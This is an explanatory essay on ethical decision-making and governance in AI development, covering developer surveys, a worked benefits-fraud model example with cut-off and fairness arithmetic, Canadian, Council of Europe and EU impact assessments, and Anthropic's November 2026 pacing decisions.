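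She faces conflicting standards. The law forbids some kinds of discrimination but may not mention districts. Other companies in her industry train models on whatever records the client supplies, and her own company has promised a delivery date. In her culture, people think it shameful to accuse someone of fraud without good cause.

She has a personal rule against treating people as suspects because of their address, which favours the random sample. She then considers the consequences. She estimates a 50% chance that the old files would cause 600 unnecessary investigations in the first year, or an expected 300. Waiting would cost the city $60,000 in undetected fraud. If she counts each unnecessary investigation as a harm worth $100, the expected harm is $30,000, and the consequences favour going ahead. At $300, the expected harm is $90,000, and they favour waiting. Her choice of figure depends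 on how much claimants matter to her compared with the city's budget.

She settles on $300 and judges that the company should wait. But her bonus depends on the delivery date, so she may still intend to say nothing. If she speaks up, her manager may reply that the contract doesn't cover the investigators' time. She trains the model on the old files and feels guilty. The model does well on a test that uses more of the old files, and the manager praises her. She learns that keeping to the schedule is rewarded, and she never meets the claimants who might have taught her otherwise.

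### Do people and AI systems decide in the same way?

Ferrell and colleagues base their model on individual decision-making and claim that it parallels the process in an autonomous AI system. To test this claim on the fraud model, suppose the developer sets the cost of missing a fraud at $1,000 and the cost of troubling an honest claimant at $300. If *p* is the probability that an application is fraudulent, the system should flag it when 1,000 × *p* is greater than 300 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 23%. This calculation closely resembles weighing consequences by their likelihood and importance. A ban on using a claimant's nationality would work like a moral rule, and retraining on new cases would be a kind of feedback.

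The fraud model does not resemble a human decision-maker at the other steps. It cannot notice that a case raises an ethical problem, since it handles every application in the same way. People gave it its two options. It does not judge one option to be right and then choose the other to earn a bonus. Even where the model does resemble a human decision-maker, it depends on a human choice, because a person set the cost of troubling an honest claimant at $300.

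O. C. Ferrell, who helped develop the adapted model, told Auburn University (2020) that AI differs from human decision-making because it follows programmed rules for a specific task and lacks the common sense to apply knowledge in a new context. That description suits a fraud classifier better than the general-purpose language models of 2026, which can discuss an unfamiliar dilemma, list the people it affects and compare the options. At least in what they write, these models go through something much more like the Hunt–Vitell steps. In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Martin Peterson maintains that AI can mimic human decisions but cannot truly make moral choices. If he is right, going through similar steps would not make a model a moral agent, and people would still have to answer for what it did.

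The adapted model is better suited to studying developers and managers than to designing the systems they build. Harbert Magazine's *The risks of having both* (2019) called for methods that "render decisions in the same way humans make ethical decisions", but Hunt and Hansen explicitly deny that the way people decide shows how they should decide. A faithful copy of the Hunt–Vitell model would include the route by which people set aside their own ethical judgement for personal gain.

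### What developers notice and how they judge it

In *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) looked for practical wisdom, the ability to do the right thing at the right time as a matter of habit. They interviewed 40 developers from around the world between February and October 2022, just before chatbots came into wide use. Only three knew nothing of the ethical debates in their field. Five had a vague idea of them, 22 could describe particular issues in some detail, usually biased data, and ten had a more nuanced understanding.

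Familiarity with ethical principles was also common in a much larger survey. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited 276 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 138 through online forums. About three-quarters had experience of developing AI. Among those who did, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, and 76% with democracy and the rule of law, the least familiar principle on the list.

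People who know about an ethical issue in general may still fail to notice it at work. Griffin and colleagues found that developers very often regarded their choices as purely technical. The developer of the fraud model might be able to explain bias in facial recognition and still see her training files as an ordinary data problem. Neither the interviews nor the survey directly tested whether developers notice ethical issues. Researchers could do so by giving developers a project with an ethical flaw that nobody mentions and counting how many raise it.

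Developers who do notice a problem are often unsure how to solve it. Of the 40 interviewees, 27 said that at some point in the previous five years they had not known the ethical thing to do while working with a dataset or model. Yet 64% of surveyed developers were at least moderately confident in their ethical decisions, and only 12% had little or no confidence. These results are compatible, since a generally confident person can still remember a hard case, but neither result shows whether the decisions were good. Baldwin and colleagues found no statistically significant link between developers' confidence and their familiarity with ethical principles, after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

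Griffin and colleagues asked developers where they had gone, or would go, for help with an ethical problem. Fifteen named colleagues and eleven named managers, while nine said there was nowhere to go. Four had access to experts. Only one would ask the community that the system affected, and nobody mentioned consulting a code of ethics. Colleagues understand the technology and are easy to reach, but they share the developer's informal norms. If everyone in a company trains models on whatever data the client supplies, a developer who asks colleagues about it will probably hear that this is normal.

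### An experiment with a code of ethics

An earlier experiment tested whether a code of ethics would help if developers did read it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the company's culture was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told everyone else only that the company had strong ethical standards.

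Each participant then read eleven short stories about dilemmas at work and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one story, the choice was whether to take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' choices in any of the stories. Removing two students who had hardly looked at the material did not change this.

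The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In the story about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of those who did not. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of that size can arise by chance, especially across eleven stories. In the hard-drive story, nearly all the students chose to stay late with or without the code, so the code had little room to improve their answers. The comparison group had also heard that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to that message.

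Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. None of them said they would write similar software, and the other students were significantly more willing to do so (*p* = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than codes of ethics do. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

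A direct replication with AI developers is hard to find, and later writers have tended to cite the result instead of repeating the test. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses it to support the claim that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. But one small experiment on software developers does not overturn the earlier evidence that codes can help. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

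### From intention to action

In *Bridging the gap*, Harrison, Ajjan and colleagues (2025) interviewed managers and executives and found that companies discussed ethical principles for AI more than they applied them. They then surveyed AI developers and found that three things affected the development of ethical AI programs: attitudes towards technology, self-efficacy (people's belief that they can do something) and subjective norms (what they think others expect of them). They conclude that managers should translate principles into rules for developers.

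Their conclusion fits the Hunt–Vitell model, in which the organisation shapes what people intend. It also fits the fraud example, where the developer would find it easier to ask for a random sample if company rules required one. However, a survey is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because working on ethical AI may itself make developers more confident and lead them to believe that their colleagues expect it.

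Developers and managers also need time, money and authority to act on good intentions. *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) summarises an earlier study in which developers felt accountable for programming errors and had the means to deal with them. They also speculated about their systems' social and ethical effects but had no means of addressing them.

Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, found a similar gap. They interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 people and checked their findings with four AI specialists. Most survey participants said personal values strongly influenced their work, but in written accounts and interviews, participants described how budgets, regulations and company priorities limited how far they could act on those values. Two-thirds of survey participants rated collaboration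 between disciplines as important or extremely critical, yet around 30% never worked with non-technical experts, such as ethicists or lawyers, and only about 4% always did.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. About half of the respondents worked in software development generally, and only about a quarter worked in both software and AI. The percentages may therefore not hold for AI developers elsewhere. The contrast between what respondents valued and what they did is more informative, because both answers came from the same group.

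Unclear responsibility may be another obstacle. Baldwin and colleagues asked 61 managers who was mainly responsible for ensuring that people followed AI ethics principles, and let them choose more than one answer. Thirty-nine chose the development team, 39 upper management, 26 the legal and compliance team, and 26 an ethics committee. Unless each group has a definite task, all of them can leave a problem to the others, just as managers can when nobody is named as responsible for a decision point.

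### How far answers can stand for conduct

Almost all this evidence is self-reported. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, 68% of those with development experience said they always or often considered ethical principles, and 12% said they rarely or never did. The researchers did not mention ethics when recruiting, to avoid attracting mainly people who cared about it, but they still warn that participants may have misremembered or given answers that made them look good. People who were more familiar with the principles also reported using them more, but those who exaggerate their familiarity may well exaggerate their use too.

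People find it harder to answer with a vague good intention when asked about a particular task. Baldwin and colleagues asked 34 requirements analysts, who write down what a system must do, how often they included ethical principles in their requirements documents. Nineteen said always or often, and eight said rarely or never. Even written records may be misleading, though. One AI researcher admitted to lying in the ethics statements of research papers by repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk, so anyone counting those statements would have recorded that the researcher considered ethics every time.

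Admissions like this are more credible than flattering answers because people have little reason to invent them. This also applies to the developers' reports that they had nowhere to turn and the practitioners' reports that they never worked with non-technical experts. These answers are good evidence that the problems exist, but not of how common they are among all developers.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, not actual decisions. They had first tried interviews, but people were uncomfortable discussing their own dilemmas. People answering a questionnaire about a fictional case don't risk losing a bonus or face an impatient manager, and these are the pressures that separate judgement from conduct in the Hunt–Vitell model. If reading a code of ethics doesn't change people's answers when they have nothing to lose, it seems unlikely to persuade someone whose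 job is at risk. But a code can also help people who have already decided to refuse an order, by giving them a reason to cite. The experiment couldn't detect this benefit because no participant had to refuse a real manager.

The feedback step is the least tested. None of these researchers followed developers from one project to the next to see whether praise or punishment changed how the developers acted. A company could begin to find out by recording each ethical objection, the response to it and whether the same person raised another.

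## Deciding whether to build a system and within what limits

Before collecting data or hiring developers, an organisation must first decide whether to build an AI system, what it will be for, and which decisions it may never make. It can most easily decide against building at this stage, when it has spent little and no employee's bonus depends on delivering the system.

Instead of building a fraud model, the benefits office could hire more investigators, check applications at random, or check every application that lacks a payslip. Suppose that 5% of applications are fraudulent and investigators have time for 1,000 checks a year. Random checks would find about 50 frauds and trouble 950 honest claimants. A model that met the office's minimum of three frauds in ten flags would find 300 frauds and trouble 700 honest claimants. The model is clearly better on those figures, but nobody knows whether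 it can reach three in ten until the office has built it. The office may not know the fraud rate either, which is a good reason to check a random sample before deciding whether to build the model.

If the managers go ahead, they also need to set limits. They might state that the model's purpose is to suggest applications for an investigator to check, and that it may never refuse, suspend or reclaim a payment. They can enforce the ban by not connecting the model to the payment system, which is more reliable than instructing staff. Because the purpose is stated, someone will have to approve a new use if the city's housing department later asks for the fraud scores to screen tenants.

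### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government turns part of this early judgement into a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for systems that make decisions about clients or help officials make them. An impact assessment is a structured estimate of whom a system could harm and how badly, made before the system is used. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duty applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a federal fraud model that only picked applications for review would probably need an assessment. A city has no such duty, but the questionnaire is openly licensed, so the benefits office could use it.

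The team first answers 65 questions about risk, and riskier answers earn more points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the team describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, and whether clients belong to disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who developed it and who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning |
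| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, and steps to reduce bias |

The total, out of 169, is the raw impact score. The team then answers 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points. Four of these, worth up to 10 points in total, are about consultation. The other 37, worth up to 67, cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and a way for clients to challenge a decision.

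The team deducts 15% from the raw score only if the safeguards earn at least 80% of their maximum (62 points or more). The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, places the project in one of four impact levels, which determine what the department must do. The requirements below come from the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but the questionnaire's current instructions still link the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

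| Level | Score | Human involvement | Approval to operate | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None required for each decision | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | None required for each decision | None | Documentation |
| III: high | 51–75% | People intervene at specified points and make the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official | Documentation and courses |
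| IV: very high | 76–100% | Same as Level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |

A department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again shortly before the system goes into production, to check that the answers describe what the team built. It publishes the second version. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

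### How safeguards can remove a human decision

Suppose the benefits office scores 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%. This puts the fraud model in Level III, so a person would have to make the final decision. The office also scores 65 of the 77 points for safeguards, or 84%, which qualifies it for a 15% deduction from its risk score. The deduction lowers that score to 83.3 points, or 49.3%. The project drops to Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision.

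Reading the deduction as 15 percentage points instead would give 43%, which is also Level II. But the two readings would put a project with a raw score of 60% at different levels. Deducting 15% of the score would leave it at 51%, still Level III, while deducting 15 percentage points would lower it to 45%, which is Level II. The first reading fits the official wording better, since the deduction is 15% "from the raw impact score".

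A department's level changes only when the department completes a new assessment with updated information, so carrying out the measures that the level requires doesn't lower it automatically. But every project needs a second assessment before production, and the department can report any safeguards it has added by then.

There is a reasonable case for the deduction because it rewards departments for testing their data, keeping records and giving people a way to appeal. These measures may protect an honest claimant better than an official who approves hundreds of flags a day without reading them. The deduction's benefit is also limited, since on the first reading only projects with raw scores between 51% and just under 59% can drop from Level III to Level II.

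However, an office can earn the deduction with safeguards that do not address the harm a human decision would prevent. Better protection of personal information, for example, does not help a claimant whom the model wrongly flags. An office could consult nobody, lose all 10 points for consultation, and still qualify with the remaining 67. The project team answers the questions itself, although it must be ready to produce supporting documents.

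Adding up points also hides severe harms. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none in any other area would score 31%, which is Level II. A real system that dangerous would almost certainly score points in other areas too, but its effects on people alone could not trigger the duty to involve a person.

The rule for missing information is harder to defend. A team that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. If the benefits office did not know the answers to questions that would have added 14 points, its raw score would be 84 instead of 98, which is 49.7%, or Level II without any safeguards. Teams know least at the start of design, so the first assessment will tend to understate the risk when it is easiest to decide not to build the system. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage teams to find the answers.

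Safeguards could reasonably reduce some of a department's obligations, such as how senior the official who approves the system must be. But whether a person must make a decision should depend on how badly the decision can hurt someone and whether anyone can undo it. The benefits office could therefore use its raw score of 58% to decide on human involvement and its adjusted score of 49.3% to set its other obligations.

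Even the Level III rule protects claimants less than it seems to. An investigator may make the final decision about whether each flagged claim is fraudulent, but the model still selects whom to investigate, and honest claimants face worry and delay from the time they are selected.

The directive doesn't prohibit a project at any score. At Levels III and IV, the official or committee that must approve the system can refuse, but the directive requires no approval at Levels I and II. The assessment mostly determines the conditions for using a system, while the department that wants the system decides whether to build it.

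### Human-rights assessments in Europe

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, addresses more directly whether to build a system. In November 2024 its committee on AI adopted an assessment method called HUDERIA. A team first studies the setting and considers whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. It then consults people the system may affect and rates each possible harm by its scale, the number of people affected, reversibility and likelihood. Finally, the team plans how to avoid or reduce the harms and how to compensate people for any that remain.

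HUDERIA does not use a points system, so a team cannot offset a wrongful accusation with good data protection. It is also only guidance, and although the Council's 2024 treaty on AI requires the countries that join it to manage risks to human rights, they may use another method. The treaty also requires governments to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. A team that follows HUDERIA may conclude that it should not build a system, but the method gives no outsider the power to stop a team that decides to go ahead.

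Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an assessment compulsory for some organisations that deploy AI. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do one for most of the high-risk systems the Act lists by area of use. Any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also do one. The benefits office would probably have to do an assessment, because the Act treats systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits as high-risk.

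Under Article 27, the office would describe how and how often it planned to use the model, which groups of people the model could affect, and how it could harm them. It would also describe how humans would oversee the model and what the office would do if the harms occurred, including how people could complain. It would then send the results to the authority that supervises AI products on the market.

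The office has to notify the authority but does not need its permission. Article 27 also does not set a level of risk at which the office must give up the project. The authority can still restrict a dangerous system under other parts of the Act, and the Act's list of banned practices rules out some projects. The assessment also comes late, because the Act requires it of the deployer before first use. By then a developer has usually built the system, and the office may have signed a contract for it.

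EU data-protection law provides a stronger check. An organisation must assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. If the risk would remain high despite its safeguards, it must consult the data-protection authority before starting, and the authority can forbid the processing. However, this outside review happens only if the organisation admits that its own safeguards are not enough.

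### A moral boundary around a system's work

An organisation that decides to build a system also has to specify the conditions in which it may work. Engineers who design self-driving cars do this with an operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which a car may drive itself. The list might allow motorways in daylight but exclude snow. It mainly describes what the car can do safely. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed also specifying what a system ought to do. Their moral operational design domain sets out the morally loaded situations in which a system may work, and staying within it is one of their conditions for meaningful human control. They applied the idea to automated vehicles and hiring software.

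For the fraud model, the technical boundary might include complete online applications for housing benefit and exclude paper forms, which the model cannot read reliably. The moral boundary would exclude some applications that the model could process well. The managers might decide that a caseworker should handle every application from someone who has fled a violent partner, however accurate the model is, because a delayed payment could leave that person with nowhere to sleep.

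The office can enforce that boundary only if it knows which applications fall outside it. It would need to ask claimants about violence at home and record their answers, which creates a sensitive file that somebody could misuse. Some claimants would not disclose the violence. The office could reduce these problems by letting claimants ask for a caseworker without giving a reason, although some dishonest claimants would probably use this to avoid the model.

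The managers also can't list every difficult situation in advance. They could treat any unfamiliar kind of case as outside the boundary until someone has approved it. This is cautious, but it sends more work back to the staff the model was meant to relieve. A boundary also doesn't settle the choices inside it, as Kozlovski objects.

### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, must decide with each generation whether to build the next. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced limits on how it would train, release and use its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and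 undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he writes that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend. The security work mainly protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. No incident prompted the delay, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026)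 reports that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. The pause delayed some launches, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following.

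Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and a first small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without human involvement. The usual rules for release do not address this risk, because a model can help design the next one before it is released. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the difference.

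The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues while pretraining waits. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

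Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates of the resulting delay are about two months and three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Their results were 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates also come from the group's model, so the similar results don't independently confirm each other.

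These figures measure delay, but the main stated purpose of Anthropic's training pause was security. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if it delayed dangerous capabilities by only three days, provided the weights were much harder to steal by then. A stronger objection is that six weeks may achieve little. Lifland, who would pause AI research as soon as possible, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

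A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training. Moving senior staff to safety work takes them away from other work, which makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also brought in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who would be well placed to check whether the pause is real.

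Some of these measures are easier to check than others. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether 14 days had passed, although the rule's effect depends heavily on which models count as advancing the frontier. The condition for resuming training, that Anthropic is satisfied, is much vaguer, and the company that wants to train the model decides whether the condition is met. Amodei's proposed law would change this by requiring a risk assessment each time a company started to train a frontier model and by letting the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because methods of assessing such risks are still poor.

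### How often an early assessment stops a project

There is very little evidence on how often early assessments lead organisations to refuse or redesign a system. Canada publishes its assessments, but the duty to publish applies to systems about to go into production. If a department drops a project after a bad first score, the public may never learn that the project existed. Redesign is almost as hard to see, because departments have to publish only the second assessment, so a reader who sees a low score can't tell whether the assessment improved the system or the system was never risky.

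Two examples from Canada's employment insurance programme illustrate the difficulty. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a system for managing the programme's workload a raw score of 30 and placed it in Level I, so a person did not have to take part in each decision. Another assessment published by the government covers a system that picks out the claims whose recalculation is most likely to change someone's benefit, a task much like the fraud model's. That system scored only 27 but was placed in Level II. On today's scale, 27 points would be 16%, well within Level I, so the department presumably used a version of the questionnaire with a lower maximum. Researchers would have to correct for such changes before comparing scores over the years.

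Organizations sometimes decide against an AI system. Reuters reported in 2021 that, after weeks of internal discussion about bias, Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. Amsterdam abandoned a welfare-fraud model, but only after building it and trying it on real applications. Individual cases can't show how often an assessment changes a decision, because nobody knows how many similar projects went ahead.

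Canada could collect better evidence with little extra work. Departments already complete the questionnaire twice, so the government could publish both versions side by side, along with a list of the projects that departments dropped in between and why they dropped them.

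## Control over data, design and training

Once the benefits office has decided to build its model, the developer must turn "pick applications worth checking" into a task that a computer can learn. This means choosing what the model predicts, which past cases it learns from, how suspicious an application must look before the model flags it, and how to compare results for different groups of claimants. These choices determine who gets investigated, although they look technical because engineers usually make them while writing code.

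### What the model predicts

The office wants to find fraud, which requires an intention to deceive, but old case files seldom show what a claimant intended. They do show whether an investigator found an error. If the developer chooses errors as the target (what the model predicts), the model will flag people who misread a form as well as people who lied. The developer could also limit the target to errors that led the city to overpay. If the target included underpayments, the model would also find some claimants whom the city owes money.

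A poor target can do serious harm even when the model predicts it well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers chose future medical costs as the target, as a stand-in for illness. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at the same risk score the Black patients were sicker. Testing how accurately the program predicted costs would not have revealed this disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

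The developer also needs labels, the recorded answers the model learns from. In the benefits office, a file has a reliable label only if an investigator checked it. If the developer counts every unchecked file as correct, the model learns that rarely investigated districts contain few errors. If the developer leaves those files out, the model is trained mostly on the heavily investigated district. Someone must also check whether the office corrected the label when a claimant won an appeal. If it didn't, the model will learn from an accusation that turned out to be wrong.

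### Where to set the cut-off

The finished model gives each application a score and flags those above a cut-off. Suppose the office receives 10,000 applications a year, 500 of them with errors, and the developer compares a strict cut-off with a loose one.

| Result | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors found | 300 | 400 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 100 |
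| People checked needlessly | 700 | 1,600 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 20% |

The loose cut-off finds 100 more errors but puts 900 more people through a needless check. A better model could lead to fewer needless checks for each error found, but somebody would still have to choose its cut-off.

Which cut-off is better depends on which of the usual performance measures is used. The loose cut-off finds 80% of the errors and the strict one finds 60%, but a larger share of the strict cut-off's flags are right. The strict cut-off also has higher overall accuracy, meaning the share of applications classified correctly (91% against 83%), but a model that never flagged anyone would score 95%. Developers often use a combined score called F1, which gives equal weight to the share of errors found and the share of flags that are right. The strict cut-off scores 0.40 on F1 and the loose one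 scores 0.32. On F2, a variant that treats finding errors as twice as important, both score exactly 0.50. Choosing one of these scores therefore also means choosing how much a missed error matters compared with a needless check.

Converting the results into money doesn't remove the judgement either. If each error found saves the city $1,000, the loose cut-off saves an extra $100,000, so it is worth using only if a needless check does less than about $111 of harm to each of the 900 people. An economist could estimate the working hours they lose, but there is no correct dollar value for the harm of spending a month under suspicion.

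Staffing limits and minimum standards can rule out some options, but people set both. The office's investigators have time for only 1,000 checks a year, so the loose cut-off is impossible unless the city hires more of them. The office's managers chose the minimum of three correct flags in ten, which would also exclude the loose cut-off if they applied it to errors. Both cut-offs would meet a minimum of two in ten.

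In practice the choice can easily fall to whoever writes the code. Common software tools flag a case when its estimated probability is above 50%, and a developer who leaves that setting alone has accepted a cut-off that nobody at the office discussed. The head of benefits is better placed to choose, because they answer to the city for both missed errors and needless checks and can ask for more staff. The developer understands the model better, but can pass on what matters by presenting the results as counts, such as 900 extra investigations, which a manager who has never heard of F1 can understand.

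*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British public bodies, recommends that data scientists, engineers, managers and subject experts work together on ethical questions at every stage of a project. When setting the cut-off, the office should also hear from claimants, who would undergo the checks, but it would be unreasonable to let them decide alone, because other residents pay for the errors.

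### Which kind of equal treatment

The office's conditions for release also require the model to flag honest claimants about equally often in every district. This measure of fairness can conflict with other equally intuitive ones.

Suppose 2,000 of the applications come from one district and 200 of them contain errors, while 8,000 come from the rest of the city and 300 of those contain errors. At the strict cut-off, the model finds 60% of the errors in both areas, and 30% of its flags are right in both, so an investigator would see no difference in quality between the two. But the model also flags 280 of the 1,800 people with correct applications in the first district, or 15.6%, compared with 420 of 7,700 elsewhere, or 5.5%. People with correct applications are therefore almost three times as likely to face a check if they live in the first district.

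The developer has not made a mistake, because the gap follows from arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of applications with errors, *s* the share of errors that the model finds, and *c* the share of its flags that are right. The share of correct applications that it flags is then

*s* × (1 − *c*)/*c* × *e*/(1 − *e*).

If *s* and *c* are the same in two districts but *e* is not, the result must differ (unless the model finds no errors or makes no wrong flags). The office therefore must choose which kind of equality it wants. It could use a stricter cut-off in the first district, which would miss more errors there, or a looser one elsewhere, which would trouble more people. Either way, the office could treat two identical applications differently because of the applicants' addresses.

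Before choosing a measure, the office should question the figure of 200 errors. If the figure comes from the heavily investigated district, a random sample might show that the district hardly differs from the others, and most of the conflict would disappear. If a real difference remained, the managers would have to choose a measure and explain it to the people who did worse under it.

### Developers at work

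Surveys show that developers often regard such choices as purely technical, but they can't show how developers make them. Ethnographers study this by spending time with teams at work. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Samir Passi and Solon Barocas drew on six months with a company's data science team. A client wanted better sales "leads", meaning people car dealers would be likely to finance. The team gradually turned this vague aim into a prediction its data could support, with credit scores as a stand-in for a good lead. Passi and Barocas argue that how a team formulates its problem can matter as much to fairness as any property of the finished model.

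Wu followed a smaller project from October to December 2023 for *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024). A Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats from small and developing states was building a system to report on international conferences. Its lab in Belgrade combined several models, which transcribed speeches, summarised them and drew diagrams of how ideas were connected. Some versions also had a chatbot, which searched the transcripts for relevant passages and passed them to a language model to write an answer. Wu visited the lab twice, joined online meetings, interviewed staff and examined code.

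Wu argues that developers' values enter a model at every step, as they define the problem, assemble data, choose an architecture and select performance measures. In a system like the foundation's, for example, someone has to decide how long a summary should be. A short one may leave out the delegates who spoke least, so a diplomat who relied on it would not know what they had said.

Auditors tend to miss choices like this because they usually arrive after the team has finished. They test the model, read documents and interview managers. Wu describes an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca in which the auditor turned the company's fairness principle into statements to check, including one about using "robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor who works this way can confirm that a dataset is broad, but may never learn which other datasets the team considered or why it rejected them. Official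 documents seldom help, because people tend to record the final decision and leave out abandoned attempts.

As a remedy, Wu proposes ethnographic audit trails, which would record developers' practices as they work. In the benefits office, such a record might show that the developer compared two cut-offs, preferred the looser one, and switched to the stricter one after learning that there weren't enough investigators. A later reviewer could then see that the choice was based on staffing, and reconsider it if the city had hired more investigators. Keeping the record would take time, and developers might behave differently with an observer in the room. Wu studied a single project and Passi and Barocas worked with a single team, so their findings show how values can enter a model but not how often developers notice or discuss them.

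### Building on another company's model

The benefits office could make all these choices because it commissioned its own model. Many organisations instead build on a general-purpose model that another company has trained. Suppose the office wants a language model to read the letters claimants attach to their applications and point out contradictions.

| Choice | Who makes it | What the office can do |
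|---|---|---|
| Text used in the first stage of training | The model's developer | Ask for documents and test the model on sample letters |
| Requests that the model refuses | The model's developer | Find out before signing a contract |
| Extra training on benefits cases | The office, if the developer allows it | Choose and check the examples |
| Instructions for reading letters | The office, within the developer's rules | Write and test them |
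| Which contradictions lead to a check | The office | Set the rule itself |
| When to change or withdraw the model | Usually the developer | Demand notice, retest or find another supplier |

The office can't inspect or change the text the model first learned from, so it may not know that the model treats letters in broken English as less believable. But it can test for this by giving the model the same letter in fluent and in broken English and comparing the results. If they differ, the office can't remove the cause, but it can change the model's instructions, train the model further if the developer allows it, or decide not to use the model.

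Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run a copy. If the office ran its own copy, it would control when to change versions and could retrain the model as it liked. The model would still be shaped by its original training data, and the office would have to maintain the system itself.

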